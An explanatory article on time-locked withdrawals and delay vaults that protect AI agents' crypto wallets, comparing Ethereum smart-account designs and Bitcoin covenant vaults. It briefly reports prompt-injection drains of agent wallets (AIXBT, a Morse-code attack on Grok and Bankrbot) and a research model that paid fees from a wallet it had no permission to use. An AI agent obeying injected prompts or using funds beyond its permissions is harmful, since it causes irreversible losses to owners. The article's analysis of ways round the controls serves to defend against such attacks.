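# Time-locked withdrawals and delay vaults for AI agents' crypto wallets

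## What is a delayed withdrawal, and why would an agent's wallet need one?

A delayed withdrawal is a transfer out of a cryptocurrency wallet that takes effect only after a fixed wait, during which someone can cancel it. A delay vault is a wallet or contract whose funds can leave only in this way. Researchers first proposed such vaults for Bitcoin, and developers have since built similar delays on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. The same tools could protect wallets held by AI agents.

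An agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and takes them without a person confirming each one. Some agents have wallets so that they can trade or pay for services. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the benefit as automation, because the agent can transact in code without human approval. It also notes that an agent with a wallet is still under human control, since the operator can shut down the model or its servers. However, a shutdown does not reverse payments the agent has already made.

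### Keys, wallets and finality

A crypto wallet holds private keys, the random codes that authorise transactions, rather than the coins themselves. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares a private key to a password and the matching public key to an email address, since other people can use the public key to send money in but not to take it out. Unlike a password, a private key can never be changed. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls it a bearer asset because whoever has the key controls the money. The owner of an ordinary web service can issue credentials with narrow powers and revoke them later, but a bare private key can be neither restricted nor revoked.

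A hot wallet keeps its keys on a device with an internet connection. A cold wallet keeps them offline, on a USB drive or a piece of paper, which makes them harder to steal but slower to use. An agent that trades at all hours needs a key its software can reach at any moment, so it uses a hot wallet.

A blockchain payment becomes permanent when it reaches finality, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum. Validators, who deposit ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) as a stake, vote on each new block of transactions. The block is final once validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for it. After that, according to the Ethereum project's explainer *Single slot finality*, nobody can alter or remove the block without destroying at least a third of all staked ether. Edgington, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, gives a stronger guarantee that only one final history can exist while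 hostile stakers hold less than a third of the stake.

Banks can often reverse a mistaken payment. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that nobody can do this on a blockchain, whether the agent made an error or a thief was steering it. They acknowledge that the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) can freeze funds, and that a rollback has happened on Ethereum at least once, but an owner who has just lost some ether can't count on either. Any protection therefore has to work before the transfer happens, and a delay gives people time to cancel a withdrawal while they still can.

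An ordinary wallet cannot delay a withdrawal, because any valid signature authorizes a transfer immediately. A smart account can, because it is a program on the blockchain that can enforce rules on its own transfers. Standards such as Ethereum's ERC-4337 let developers write those rules without giving one key all the authority. A multisig wallet requires signatures from a set number of its keys, such as three out of five, so one stolen key is not enough to move funds. The main rule in a delay vault is a timelock, which stops an action from taking effect before a given time.

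### The AIXBT drain

AIXBT is an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets. On March 18, 2025, an intruder got into the dashboard its operators used to run it and queued two malicious prompts, and the agent responded by sending away 55.5 ether. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the break-in at 2:00 AM UTC and the loss at about $106,200, though it describes each step as alleged. The money was real ether from a "simulation wallet", which the agent used to build model portfolios, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, but these measures could not recover the ether already sent.

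The bot and its maintainer then gave different explanations. The AIXBT account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", but Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* pointed out that it also gave the loss as only 30 ether. The maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, insisted that nobody had manipulated the agent and blamed unauthorised access to the team's infrastructure. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), whose summary is AI-generated, includes both the breached dashboard and the malicious prompts. The Block had no detailed technical breakdown and left open whether the incident was an exploit or a scam. Although the maintainer had a product to defend, that version is probably closer to the truth, because a language model's posts about its own behaviour are poor evidence and these posts got a number wrong.

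If the ether had been in a delay vault with a 24-hour window, the team would probably have had enough time to stop the transfer. The window is the time between when someone queues a transfer and when anyone can execute it. The agent would have given the same order, but the vault would have held the transfer in a queue, and the team could have cancelled it until 2:00 the next morning. The team had already reacted by the time of The Block's story, which is dated 2:11 PM Eastern time, about sixteen hours after the break-in. A one-hour window might well have been too short.

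That estimate slightly overstates how much a delay would have helped, because the team was reacting to money that had already gone, and the account was posting about the loss. A transfer waiting in a queue attracts less attention unless a watcher, which can be a person or a program, monitors the queue and raises the alarm. The intruder also had access to the dashboard, so if the team had put the cancel button or the setting for the length of the delay there, the vault might have held the intruder up by only a few minutes.

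Still, the delay would have applied whoever was right about the cause, and the causes of unwanted transfers vary. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who used a Morse code message to trick xAI's chatbot, Grok, and a second bot, Bankrbot, into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of that money later came back, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, but the wallet's owners had no way to force its return on the blockchain. Marino and Juels describe an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that meant to tip someone $100 and sent $450,000 worth of tokens, with no attacker involved. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model working on a trading app paid fees from a wallet it had no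 permission to use, though only in test tokens of little value. A filter against malicious prompts would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but a delay on large transfers would have given its owner a chance to notice the mistake.

### The parts of a delay

Every delay design has the same steps. Someone queues a transfer, a waiting period passes during which someone may cancel it, and if nobody does, someone executes it. The documentation for the *Timelock Controller*, contract code from the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin, names each step. A proposer schedules an operation, which moves from the state "Unset" to "Waiting". After at least a minimum delay, the operation automatically becomes "Ready". An executor can then trigger it, after which it is "Done". In a vault for an agent, the agent would be the proposer and each large payment would be an operation.

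Until a queued transfer executes, a canceller (a person, key or service with the power to stop it) can return the operation to "Unset". The proposer can then queue it again, which restarts the full delay. A thief who still controls the agent can therefore keep queueing transfers, and the canceller has to keep cancelling them until someone cuts off the agent's access.

After the delay ends, somebody must still execute the withdrawal, because a program on a blockchain runs only when a person or another program calls it. This step does little to protect the owner if anyone can take it. If the owner of an OpenZeppelin timelock appoints no executors, anyone may execute an operation that is ready. Gnosis Guild's *Delay Modifier*, an add-on for the multisig wallet Safe, queues transactions and lets anyone execute the next one after a cooldown, unless the owner has skipped it or an optional expiry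 date has passed. A thief has every reason to execute a transfer they have queued, so in practice it goes through if the owner does nothing.

The delay must also apply to attempts to shorten or remove it. In OpenZeppelin's design, anyone who wants to change the minimum delay after setup, including an intruder, must queue the change and wait out the existing delay. A contributor to Safe's forum noted in the proposal *Self-locked assets for individuals* that a Safe's owner can remove an add-on module, and so can bypass a delay that exists only as a module. An agent must therefore not hold a key that can remove the delay on its wallet.

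Most of this machinery was developed for a different problem. In *Timelock Guard*, Cuesta Cañada (2026) explains that timelocks traditionally reassured a financial protocol's users that they would see any change its owners planned and could withdraw their money if they disliked it. Cuesta Cañada, an engineer at the blockchain project Optimism, wants timelocks to stop outside attackers too, and thinks that one could likely have prevented the theft from the crypto exchange Bybit. Even when hackers have obtained all the signatures that a malicious transaction needs, a timelock exposes the transaction before it runs, though this helps only if somebody is watching.

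### Delays, limits and approvals

A delay is one of several ways an owner could limit an agent. Marino and Juels suggest that researchers explore caps on an agent's funding and spending, multisigs that require a signature from a human or a more trusted agent, and human approval for transactions that look anomalous. These controls handle a bad transfer differently from a delay, though people sometimes confuse them.

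A spending limit of 5 ether a day would block the 55.5 ether transfer outright. It would also block an honest payment of that size, and a thief could still take 5 ether a day and have the full amount on the twelfth day. Under an approval rule, the transfer would wait until someone approved it, and if no one answered, no money would move. Under a delay, the transfer could go through after 24 hours unless someone rejected it first.

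If the owner is away, required approval holds up legitimate payments, while a delay lets bad ones through, so approval looks better on security alone. But nearly all of an agent's transfers are presumably legitimate, and an owner who must approve each large one has to supervise the agent again, which the wallet was supposed to make unnecessary. With a delay, the owner needs to act only on the rare bad transfer. People also check approvals less carefully over time. Marino and Juels want research into how agents might deceive people into rubber-stamping requests, and someone who has approved fifty routine payments may be easy to deceive. Delays may not do better here, because someone who approves without reading would probably also ignore an alert about a queued transfer, and the bad transfer would go through either way.

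A sensible way for an owner to combine these rules is to let the agent spend up to a limit immediately and delay anything larger. The float is the part of the funds that the agent can spend without delay.

### Window, float and the canceller's time

How well a delay vault works depends mostly on the length of the window, the size of the float, and the time a canceller needs to act.

A thief can take the float immediately, even if every other safeguard works. With a float of 5 ether, AIXBT's intruder would have got 5 ether at once and had to queue the other 50.5. With a float of 60, the intruder could have taken all 55.5 without delay. A larger float lets the agent make more of its payments immediately, but it also increases the loss that no canceller can stop.

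The other two quantities are in a race. The canceller's time includes noticing the transfer, deciding that it is wrong, and getting the cancellation recorded on the blockchain, and the delay protects the money only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to record < window.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity and accountability for autonomous agents, gives the example of an agent suspected of running on a tampered model. The agent submits a $50,000 trade that cannot execute until 64 blocks have passed. Its owner, Alice, revokes its trading rights 5 blocks after the submission. The revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it is settled by block 25, and the contract rejects the trade at block 64. If Alice had waited until block 50, her revocation would have become final only at around block 70, when the trade could already have executed.

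Alice's real deadline was therefore block 44. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so she had a little under nine minutes of the almost thirteen-minute window to notice and decide. The example also assumes finality after 20 blocks. Ethereum takes about 15 minutes, so a 64-block window would close before any cancellation became final. A window this short could still work on most days, because a cancellation normally takes effect as soon as a block includes it, and waiting for finality guards against the rarer case in which the network reorders its recent blocks. But the canceller would have to react within minutes, and the public record of the AIXBT drain shows only that its team reacted within about sixteen hours.

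## How does a smart account hold a transfer and let someone cancel it?

A smart account can hold a transfer because the agent sends a payment request to a contract instead of sending the money itself. Someone can cancel the transfer by changing the contract's record of that request before anyone triggers the payment. Designs differ in who can cancel and whether some keys can be used to skip the wait.

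### The Zodiac Delay Modifier

The Delay Modifier is part of Zodiac, Gnosis Guild's collection of tools for Safe accounts. Its code is short, and at least two companies rely on it.

A Safe can make a payment when enough of its owners sign a transaction, as in any multisig, or when a module instructs it to, without any owner's signature. A module is an outside contract or key that the owners have approved in advance. Gnosis Guild designed the modifier to go between a module and the Safe, so that the module's instructions reach the Safe only after a wait. In an agent's wallet, the agent's key can be the module, because the modifier checks only that a request comes from an address on its list or is signed by one.

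The contract code on Gnosisscan, a public record of activity on the Gnosis blockchain, manages the queue with two counters. One holds the number that the next new request will get (the back of the queue), and the other holds the number of the next request to execute (the front). When the agent queues a transfer, the contract stores the time and a hash of the transfer, a short code that would change if anyone altered the details. It then adds one to the back counter and publishes the full details in the blockchain's event log, where a watcher can read them.

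Anyone can execute the transfer at the front of the queue by submitting its details again. If they match the hash and the cooldown (the contract's name for the window) has passed, the contract advances the queue by one and triggers the payment from the Safe.

The owner can set an expiry period of at least 60 seconds, which starts when the cooldown ends. If the owner leaves it at zero, transfers never expire, so a suspicious transfer that nobody executes on the first day could still be executed a month later.

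The queue is strictly first in, first out, so a failed payment can block later ones even when no one is attempting theft. Suppose an agent queues a payment of 40,000 tokens, but the Safe has only 30,000 when the cooldown ends. The payment fails, the front counter does not advance, and every later transfer waits until someone tops up the Safe, the payment expires, or the owner skips it.

Users also can't count on a slow executor to give them extra time to cancel. Gnosisscan's log for one deployed copy of the modifier lists five transactions between October 2025 and January 2026, each executed exactly 3 minutes and 5 seconds after it was queued. That regularity suggests that a program executes each transaction as soon as a three-minute cooldown allows.

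### A cancellation at 09:00

Suppose the cooldown is 24 hours, transfers never expire, and the queue is empty, with both counters at 7. At 02:00 on Tuesday, a thief who controls the agent queues a transfer of 40,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The contract stores it as number 7 and raises the counter for the back of the queue to 8. If the thief tries to execute the transfer before 02:00 on Wednesday, the transaction fails.

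The owner sees the transfer at 09:00 on Tuesday, with 17 hours left, and sets the front counter to 8, which puts the transfer, number 7, behind the front. Nobody can move the counter back, because the contract only accepts a number higher than the current one. When the thief tries again at 02:00 on Wednesday, the contract rejects the call because the queue is empty.

The contract has no function that removes a single transfer. The owner can only move the front past it, which **also voids every unexecuted transfer queued earlier**. Suppose the agent queued an honest payment of 3,000 USDC at 01:00 as number 7, the thief's transfer followed at 02:00 as number 8, and another honest payment of 500 USDC was queued at 03:00 as number 9. Setting the front to 9 voids the theft and the 3,000 USDC payment, but not the 500 USDC payment. If the agent queues the 3,000 USDC again at 09:05, it will arrive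 about eight hours late.

It is simpler for the owner to cancel at once and pay the 3,000 directly from the Safe, because the owners' own transactions don't go through the queue. The owner could instead wait until 01:00 on Wednesday, execute the queued payment, and then cancel the theft before 02:00, but that is too risky with 40,000 USDC at stake and only an hour to act in the middle of the night.

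Cancelling by counter works better against a thief who floods the queue, because the owner can void a hundred transfers in one call by moving the counter past the last one. To stop new transfers, the owner should also remove the agent's key from the list of modules. Removing the key is not enough by itself, because transfers already in the queue stay there and anyone can execute them. The safest order is to remove the key first and then clear the queue, and a Safe can batch both steps into one transaction.

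An owner who can't tell whether the 40,000 USDC transfer is a theft can also delay it by raising the cooldown. This works because the contract looks up the cooldown when someone tries to execute a transfer, rather than fixing it when the agent queues it. If the owner raises the cooldown to 72 hours on Tuesday morning, the transfer has to wait until 02:00 on Friday. But someone who got control of that setting could cut the cooldown to zero and release everything in the queue immediately.

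### Why the agent must not be an owner

The Delay Modifier can delay only the requests that arrive through it, and a transaction signed by a Safe's owners goes straight to the Safe. If the agent's key were an owner of a Safe that needs one signature, the thief could have sent the 40,000 USDC at 02:00 and had it a few seconds later. The same would happen if someone had approved the agent's key as a module on the Safe itself. The agent's key should therefore be only on the modifier's list.

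The Safe usually also owns the modifier, so whoever can sign for the Safe can change the cooldown, skip transfers and add new keys to the list.

An agent that can only queue transactions can still do more than request payments, because the queue accepts any instruction. Safe's account recovery feature relies on this. The owners name a recoverer, such as a relative or a backup key, who can queue a transaction that replaces all the owners. The default delay is 28 days, and the existing owners can cancel the change until someone executes it, even after the delay ends. In Blockworks' *Safe social recovery eases private key management*, Safe's Lukas Schor says that only the recoverer can start a recovery and only the Safe can cancel it.

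An agent's key on the modifier's list has the same power as a recoverer, but with a 24-hour wait instead of a 28-day one. A thief who steals that key might therefore queue a zero-value transaction that makes the thief's own key the Safe's only owner. If nobody cancels it, a day later the thief controls the Safe and can make any transaction without delay. A watcher that looks only for large amounts would miss this. One remedy is another contract that restricts what the agent may queue.

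The bypass also means that the modifier offers no protection if a thief steals an owner's key. Gnosis Pay, which provides payment cards linked to Safe accounts, describes a solution in *about GP safe*. When it sets up an account, it transfers ownership of the Safe to an address that nobody controls and puts the customer's key on the delay module instead, so the customer's own transactions also wait, typically for three minutes. *Self-locked assets for individuals*, a post on Safe's forum, suggests the same setup, along with a separate role that can trade without delay.

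An ownerless Safe makes cancellation awkward, though. If the Safe still owns the modifier, only a transaction from the Safe can cancel. With no working owners, that transaction has to wait in the queue behind the transfer it is meant to stop. The code allows a different address to own the modifier, but that address could also set the cooldown to zero and add itself to the list of modules, so it would have full control of the account. For an agent's wallet, it seems better to keep human owners, with their keys offline, and accept that those keys can skip the delay, since an owner who discovers a theft will probably want to move money quickly.

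### OpenZeppelin's delayed executor

Cancelling a transfer in the Delay Modifier also voids the earlier ones because it keeps them in a queue, but a contract can delay transfers without one. OpenZeppelin's *Account* documents a delayed executor for accounts that follow ERC-7579, a standard for smart accounts built from interchangeable modules. The executor gives every operation its own identifier and timer, so the owner can cancel the thief's 40,000 USDC transfer without affecting the payments before and after it, and a failed operation doesn't block the others.

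An operation starts as "Unknown", becomes "Scheduled" when someone queues it, and becomes "Ready" when its delay ends. It then becomes "Executed" or "Expired", unless someone cancels it while it is Scheduled or Ready, which makes it "Canceled". Unlike OpenZeppelin's older Timelock Controller, the delayed executor never accepts a canceled operation again. But a thief can get around this by changing the salt, an arbitrary number in the operation's identifier, to create a new operation with the same effect.

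OpenZeppelin lets the developer decide who may schedule and cancel operations. Its sample check accepts calls only from the account itself. If the agent controls the account, the developer needs to add a separate canceller, because otherwise only the agent that ordered a theft could cancel it. By default, anyone may execute an operation once it is ready. As with the Safe, the executor delays only operations that pass through it, so a key that can act for the account directly faces no delay.

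As in the Timelock Controller, a change to the delay takes effect only after the current delay, or after a fixed minimum period if that is longer. In a December 2025 audit, OpenZeppelin found a way around this rule. With a seven-day delay and a five-day minimum period, someone could uninstall the module, reinstall it with a four-day delay, and have the shorter delay in force after three days. The developers fixed this, but uninstalling still doesn't clear scheduled operations, so an old transfer could become executable if the owner later reinstalls the module.

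The audit also describes how a cancellation can fail. The contract computes a transfer's identifier from the exact bytes of the instruction, but different bytes can encode the same payment. If the owner's software re-encodes the instruction in a standard form before cancelling, the identifier doesn't match and the contract rejects the cancellation, while the thief can still execute the original. The developers declined to change this, which they consider an inconvenience rather than a security risk. They advise wallet makers to have their software copy the bytes from the event log. That's reasonable advice, but a thief would choose a non-standard encoding on purpose, and the owner would discover the problem during the delay, with limited time to fix it. Anyone who builds a vault on this code should first test cancelling a transfer with a non-standard encoding.

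### Rhinestone's Cold Storage Hook

A hook is a module that checks an account's transactions as they happen. Rhinestone's *Cold Storage Hook* lets stored assets leave only after a wait, and only to one address. The user requests a withdrawal, waits, and then makes the transfer. According to Rhinestone's *getColdStorageHook*, the storage account is a subaccount usually owned by the user's main smart account.

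Rhinestone's documentation mentions no way to cancel a request, so protection against theft has to come from the single destination. If a thief takes over the agent and requests a withdrawal of 40,000 USDC, the money arrives a day later at an address the human owner chose, and the thief gains nothing unless they also control that address.

The hook's protection depends on the choice of address. If the address is well guarded and the agent can't spend from it, the hook protects the money even when nobody is watching. But the agent then can't pay anyone from storage, and a person has to refill its spending account by hand. If the address is the agent's own spending account, refills are automatic, but a patient thief can request everything in storage, wait out the delay, and take the money from the spending account. To prevent this without a cancel step, the owner would have to cut off the agent's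 access to that account in time.

Ackee Blockchain audited the hook in spring 2024, along with Rhinestone's 11 other core modules. It reported 32 findings, seven of them high severity, and advised against using the contracts until Rhinestone had fixed all the severe ones. Most of these concerned other modules. The recommendation that names the hook is to correct a condition on module types.

### Optimism's Timelock Guard

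Optimism's Timelock Guard delays transactions signed by a Safe's owners but not those sent by modules, the reverse of the Delay Modifier. A guard is a contract that the Safe calls before executing a transaction its owners have signed, and this one blocks the transaction unless someone scheduled it long enough ago. Optimism's specification, *Safer Safes*, warns that any module on the Safe must be safe without the guard's protection.

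In *An easy to use timelock for the Safe Wallet*, a developer on Safe's forum had complained that the Delay Modifier was aimed at modules and needed a convoluted setup to protect an ordinary wallet. That developer had built a guard too. With Optimism's guard, the owners collect their signatures as usual and someone submits them to schedule the transaction. After the wait, one of the current owners must execute it, so a thief who has tricked people into signing without stealing any keys could schedule the transaction but not carry it out.

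The cancellation rule is the most original part. Cuesta Cañada explains that gathering a full set of signers in a crisis can be hard, so a single owner can cancel the first bad transaction. If one signature were always enough, though, a thief with one stolen key could cancel everything the honest owners tried to do. The number of signatures needed therefore goes up by one with each cancellation and drops back to one when a transaction executes. It never exceeds

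min(quorum, total owners − quorum + 1),

where the quorum is the number of signatures the Safe needs to act. The second term is the number of owners who could block any transaction just by refusing to sign.

On a Safe with five owners and a quorum of three, both terms equal three. A thief with one key can cancel the first transaction the honest owners schedule, but not the second, because cancelling the second takes two signatures. The honest owners should use that second transaction to remove the stolen key. The rule also makes defense harder if a thief has obtained three owners' signatures on several transactions. The thief can schedule them all at once, and the owners then need one signature to cancel the first, two for the second and three for each one after that.

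The rule doesn't work for the Safe an agent would need, because an agent can act without a person only if it is an owner of a Safe with a quorum of one. If the agent and its human are the two owners, the formula gives min(1, 2) = 1, and the threshold never rises. The human can cancel every transfer scheduled by a thief who has the agent's key, but the thief can also cancel the human's attempts to remove that key. Neither can succeed while both keep cancelling, but the thief can steal funds if the human misses just one transfer.

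Optimism's specification includes a possible solution, a fallback owner who can challenge the Safe to show that its owners are still active. If no response comes in time, the fallback owner becomes the sole owner. The thief would try to respond, but the response is an owner's transaction and has to wait, so the human could cancel it. This should work, but it would be slow, since the response period must be at least twice the delay. A simpler solution is to make the agent a module behind a Delay Modifier.

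Using both contracts delays the agent's transfers and any transaction signed with a stolen owner key, but it can also make cancellation too slow. When the Safe owns the Delay Modifier, cancelling an agent's transfer takes an owner-signed transaction, which the guard delays like any other. With a 24-hour delay on each contract, a cancellation that the owner starts at 09:00 on Tuesday takes effect at 09:00 on Wednesday, seven hours after the thief could have taken the money. Anyone combining the contracts needs a much longer delay on the agent's transfers than on the owners' transactions.

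The Timelock Guard is easier to monitor than the Delay Modifier. The Delay Modifier stores only a hash of each transfer, so a watcher must catch the event log entry to get the details. Cuesta Cañada reports that monitoring tools often miss such events, or that attackers can trick them into missing them. The Timelock Guard therefore stores every pending transaction in full, and anyone can read the whole list.

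Owners also have to be careful when they remove the guard, because the signatures on a cancelled transaction remain valid for the Safe and only the guard blocks the transaction. Cuesta Cañada recommends advancing the Safe's own transaction counter after each cancellation, which invalidates the old signatures.

| Design | What waits | Who may queue | Who may cancel | Who may execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
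| Delay Modifier | Modules' transactions | Any key on its list of modules | The modifier's owner, usually the Safe | Anyone |
| Delayed executor | Operations sent through it | Whoever the developer chooses | Whoever the developer chooses | Anyone, unless the developer adds a check |
| Cold Storage Hook | Withdrawals from storage | The account's user | Nobody, according to the documentation | The account's user, to one address |
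| Timelock Guard | Owners' transactions | Anyone with a full quorum of signatures | One owner at first, then more | A current owner |

### Delays enforced by a contract or by a server

A wallet provider can also enforce a delay on its own server, without a contract. Backpack Learn's *withdrawal delay* describes such a system. Each withdrawal sits in a database with a release time, and a program regularly collects those whose release time has passed. The customer gets an email with the release time. Withdrawals to addresses that have been in the customer's address book for longer than the delay skip the wait.

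This kind of delay works only if money can't move without the provider. If the agent has the full private key, a thief who gets the key can sign a transfer and send it directly to the blockchain, bypassing the provider's database. The provider must therefore either hold the key or be required to sign each transfer.

When that condition holds, a server has advantages over a contract. Cancelling means editing a database, so it takes effect immediately and costs no transaction fee. With a contract, the canceller has to get a transaction into a block, and Optimism's specification recommends allowing extra time for network congestion. A server can also email or phone the owner, whereas Safe's recovery feature launched without notifications, so owners had to open the app to find out that someone was trying to take over their account. The provider can also fix a faulty rule in an afternoon, which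 is harder to do once a contract is in use.

The weakness is that the owner has to trust the provider's staff, its security and its survival as a business. An intruder who can write to the database can change the release time. In the system Backpack Learn describes, the program also collects any withdrawal with no release time, so erasing the release time could remove the delay unless another check catches it. If the company fails or its servers go down, the owner may be unable to withdraw anything.

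A contract keeps enforcing the delay even if the thief takes over the provider's website, its database and the agent, so the 40,000 USDC will still wait 24 hours. *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025), written for crypto exchanges by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends mandatory delays on all critical actions, with active monitoring so that a response team can act during the delay. The vault's owner still has to trust the people who wrote the code. OpenZeppelin's December 2025 audit found a critical flaw in the part of its account code that installs modules. An attacker with a valid signature for an installation could have run any other instruction in the same request without a valid signature for that instruction. The developers fixed the flaw, but a delay would have given little protection to an account where someone had already exploited it.

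For most of the money in an agent's wallet, the contract seems the better place to enforce the delay. A server break-in is a likely cause of agent failure, as the AIXBT drain showed, and it would probably also disable a delay running on the same server. A provider can still add alerts.

Gnosis Pay already combines a contract that enforces a three-minute wait with a company server that submits the transactions and pays the fees. The server can't shorten the delay or forge a customer's signature. But Gnosis Pay's *Owner Management* describes a process in which the customer's software asks the server for the data to sign, and the company's sample code signs whatever the server returns. An intruder on the server could send data that adds the intruder's own key to the account, and a customer who didn't decode it would sign it. Because the signature would be valid, the contract would start the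 delay, and the customer would have three minutes to notice.

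## How does a Bitcoin vault delay a withdrawal?

Bitcoin has no smart accounts, so a Bitcoin vault has to build the delay into the rules for spending the coins. The owner locks the coins so that they can move only to an intermediate stage, where they must wait while the owner can still redirect them to safety. Bitcoin's current rules don't support this directly, and developers have spent ten years proposing changes that would.

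### Coins that carry conditions

On Ethereum, a contract can hold a balance and a list of pending withdrawals. Bitcoin instead records separate coins. Each coin is an amount of money plus a script, a short program that specifies what a spender must provide, usually a signature from a particular key. Spending a coin destroys it and creates new ones, with amounts and scripts the spender chooses.

A script can include a timelock, but a timelock alone makes a poor vault because its countdown starts when the coin is created. Suppose an owner locks 10 BTC for 144 blocks, or about a day, since Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes. Nobody, including the owner, can spend the money during that day, but after that a thief with the key can take all of it immediately.

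The script must force the spender to move the money into a second coin with its own timelock, so that the wait starts when someone tries to withdraw. Ordinary scripts can't do this because they check who is spending a coin, not where the money goes next. A rule that restricts where a coin can go is called a covenant.

Möser, Eyal and Sirer published the first formal design for a vault in *Bitcoin Covenants* (2016). Their design adds an instruction to Bitcoin's script language that checks whether a spending transaction creates a coin with a given amount and a script that fits a given pattern. The owner's everyday key can move the money only into an intermediate coin, which can be spent in two ways. After 100 blocks, or about 17 hours, a chosen key can spend it freely. A separate recovery key, preferably kept offline, can spend it without waiting. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure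 Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) compares using the recovery key to calling the bank to report a stolen credit card, and argues that thieves will try less hard to steal keys if they expect to lose the money again.

Even people who store their keys carefully need a vault. Wang's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* cites the July 2026 hack of Coldcard hardware wallets, in which attackers reconstructed private keys and drained more than 5,200 addresses. A vault would have given the owners a chance to rescue their coins after the thieves had the keys.

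### Signing in advance and deleting the key

An owner can imitate a covenant under Bitcoin's current rules by signing the permitted transactions in advance and then deleting the key. Suppose an owner wants to hold 10 BTC in reserve for a trading agent. The owner creates a temporary key and prepares a deposit of 10 BTC to it, but doesn't publish it yet. The owner then uses the temporary key to sign one transaction that moves the deposit into a halfway coin, and another that moves the halfway coin to a recovery address, which is fixed in advance and has better protected keys. Finally, the owner deletes the temporary key and publishes the deposit.

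From then on, the 10 BTC can move only as the signed transactions allow. Publishing the first transaction starts a withdrawal, and after the delay the agent's key can spend that transaction's output. Until then, anyone with a copy of the second transaction can use it to send the money to the recovery address. A thief who steals that copy gains nothing, because the transaction pays only the owner.

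The method works today, but the network can't check that the owner really deleted the key, and anyone with a surviving copy could sign a transaction that skips the delay. In *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), Swambo, Hommel and colleagues address this risk by spreading the temporary keys over several hardware devices. They were developing software for custom devices because nothing on the market could both delete keys securely and store the signed transactions.

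The owner also has to fix the amounts at the start. Someone who has signed a withdrawal of 10 BTC can't withdraw 0.5 BTC. To allow that, they would need to split the reserve into twenty coins of 0.5 BTC, each with its own pair of signed transactions. *BIP 345* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023), a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal for a better kind of vault, lists further drawbacks. The owner must choose in advance how to pay network fees, and a fee that is too low on a busy day could leave the recovery transaction unconfirmed when the window runs out. If the owner loses the signed transactions, the money is lost. Any second payment to the vault's address is also lost, because no signed transaction exists for the new coin and nobody has the key to make one, so an agent's customers should never pay into the vault directly.

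The hardest choice is whether to fix the final destination at setup. If the owner fixes it, the vault works for only one planned payment. If the owner leaves it open, as in the example above, a watcher can see that money has entered the halfway stage but not where it will go. Wang points out that a theft then looks identical to an honest withdrawal until the delay is over.

That weakness matters for agents because a thief doesn't need to start a withdrawal. Swambo and colleagues describe a thief who has stolen the keys to the active wallet, the one in daily use, and waits for the owner to release money from the vault. The owner has no reason to cancel a withdrawal they ordered themselves, so the thief takes the coins when the timelock ends. Swambo and colleagues propose dividing the reserve among many vault coins and releasing them slowly. Rhinestone's Cold Storage Hook has the same problem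 when it allows withdrawals only to the agent's spending account.

### The four transactions of BIP 345

BIP 345 would let the owner choose the amount and destination when withdrawing. It would add two script instructions, OP_VAULT and OP_VAULT_RECOVER, and combine them with a timelock and OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY. This last instruction, from the earlier proposal BIP 119, limits a coin to an exact set of payments.

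Suppose the owner puts 10 BTC in such a vault with a delay of 144 blocks and gives the agent the trigger key, which can start withdrawals. The deposit is the vault transaction, which locks the coins in a script with two branches, one for withdrawals and one that leads only to the recovery address.

At 09:00 on Monday, the agent wants to send 0.5 BTC to an exchange, so it publishes a trigger transaction that splits the vault's coin in two. The 0.5 BTC goes into a waiting coin, which can be sent only to either the exchange's address after 144 blocks or the recovery address. The other 9.5 BTC returns to the vault under its original conditions, so the agent can start another withdrawal immediately. That coin can also still be sent to the recovery address.

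At about 09:00 on Tuesday, the withdrawal transaction pays the exchange. In O'Beirne and Sanders's main example script, this step needs no signature because the trigger transaction has already fixed who gets the money.

Suppose a thief steals the trigger key and, at 02:00 on Tuesday, triggers a withdrawal of the remaining 9.5 BTC to an unknown address. The trigger transaction makes the destination public, so a watcher can compare it with an allowlist and alert the owner. The owner then publishes a recovery transaction that sends the 9.5 BTC to the recovery address. The owner can do this until the thief's withdrawal confirms, which would happen at about 02:00 on Wednesday at the earliest. The payment to the exchange is a separate coin, so the owner can let it finish.

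If the thief had triggered a withdrawal of only 1 BTC, the owner would still need to recover the other 8.5 BTC, because the thief could use the same key again. One recovery transaction can collect both amounts if they share a recovery address.

Recovery is more drastic than cancelling a transfer in Ethereum's Delay Modifier, which leaves the money in the Safe. After a recovery the vault is empty, so the thief's key is useless, but the agent also has nothing to spend until someone fetches the recovery keys and sets up a new vault. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest making those keys very hard to reach. An owner could generate a key on an old computer, keep it only on paper and destroy the computer, or use a multisig of devices from different manufacturers. This protects well against theft but makes it harder to get the agent running again after a false alarm.

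The owner also has to decide who may start a recovery. In the simplest version, anyone who knows the vault's location and the details of the recovery address can start one without a key. The first recovery makes those details public. Any stranger can then sweep every other coin with the same recovery address to that address, including the waiting payment to the exchange, so the money would be safe but the exchange wouldn't get it. O'Beirne and Sanders therefore recommend a separate authorisation key for starting recoveries, written down on paper in several copies. If the owner lost both this key and the trigger key, the coins would probably be lost too. A thief who stole both could only send the money to the owner's recovery address. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants*, a website comparing the designs, classes this as denial of service rather than theft.

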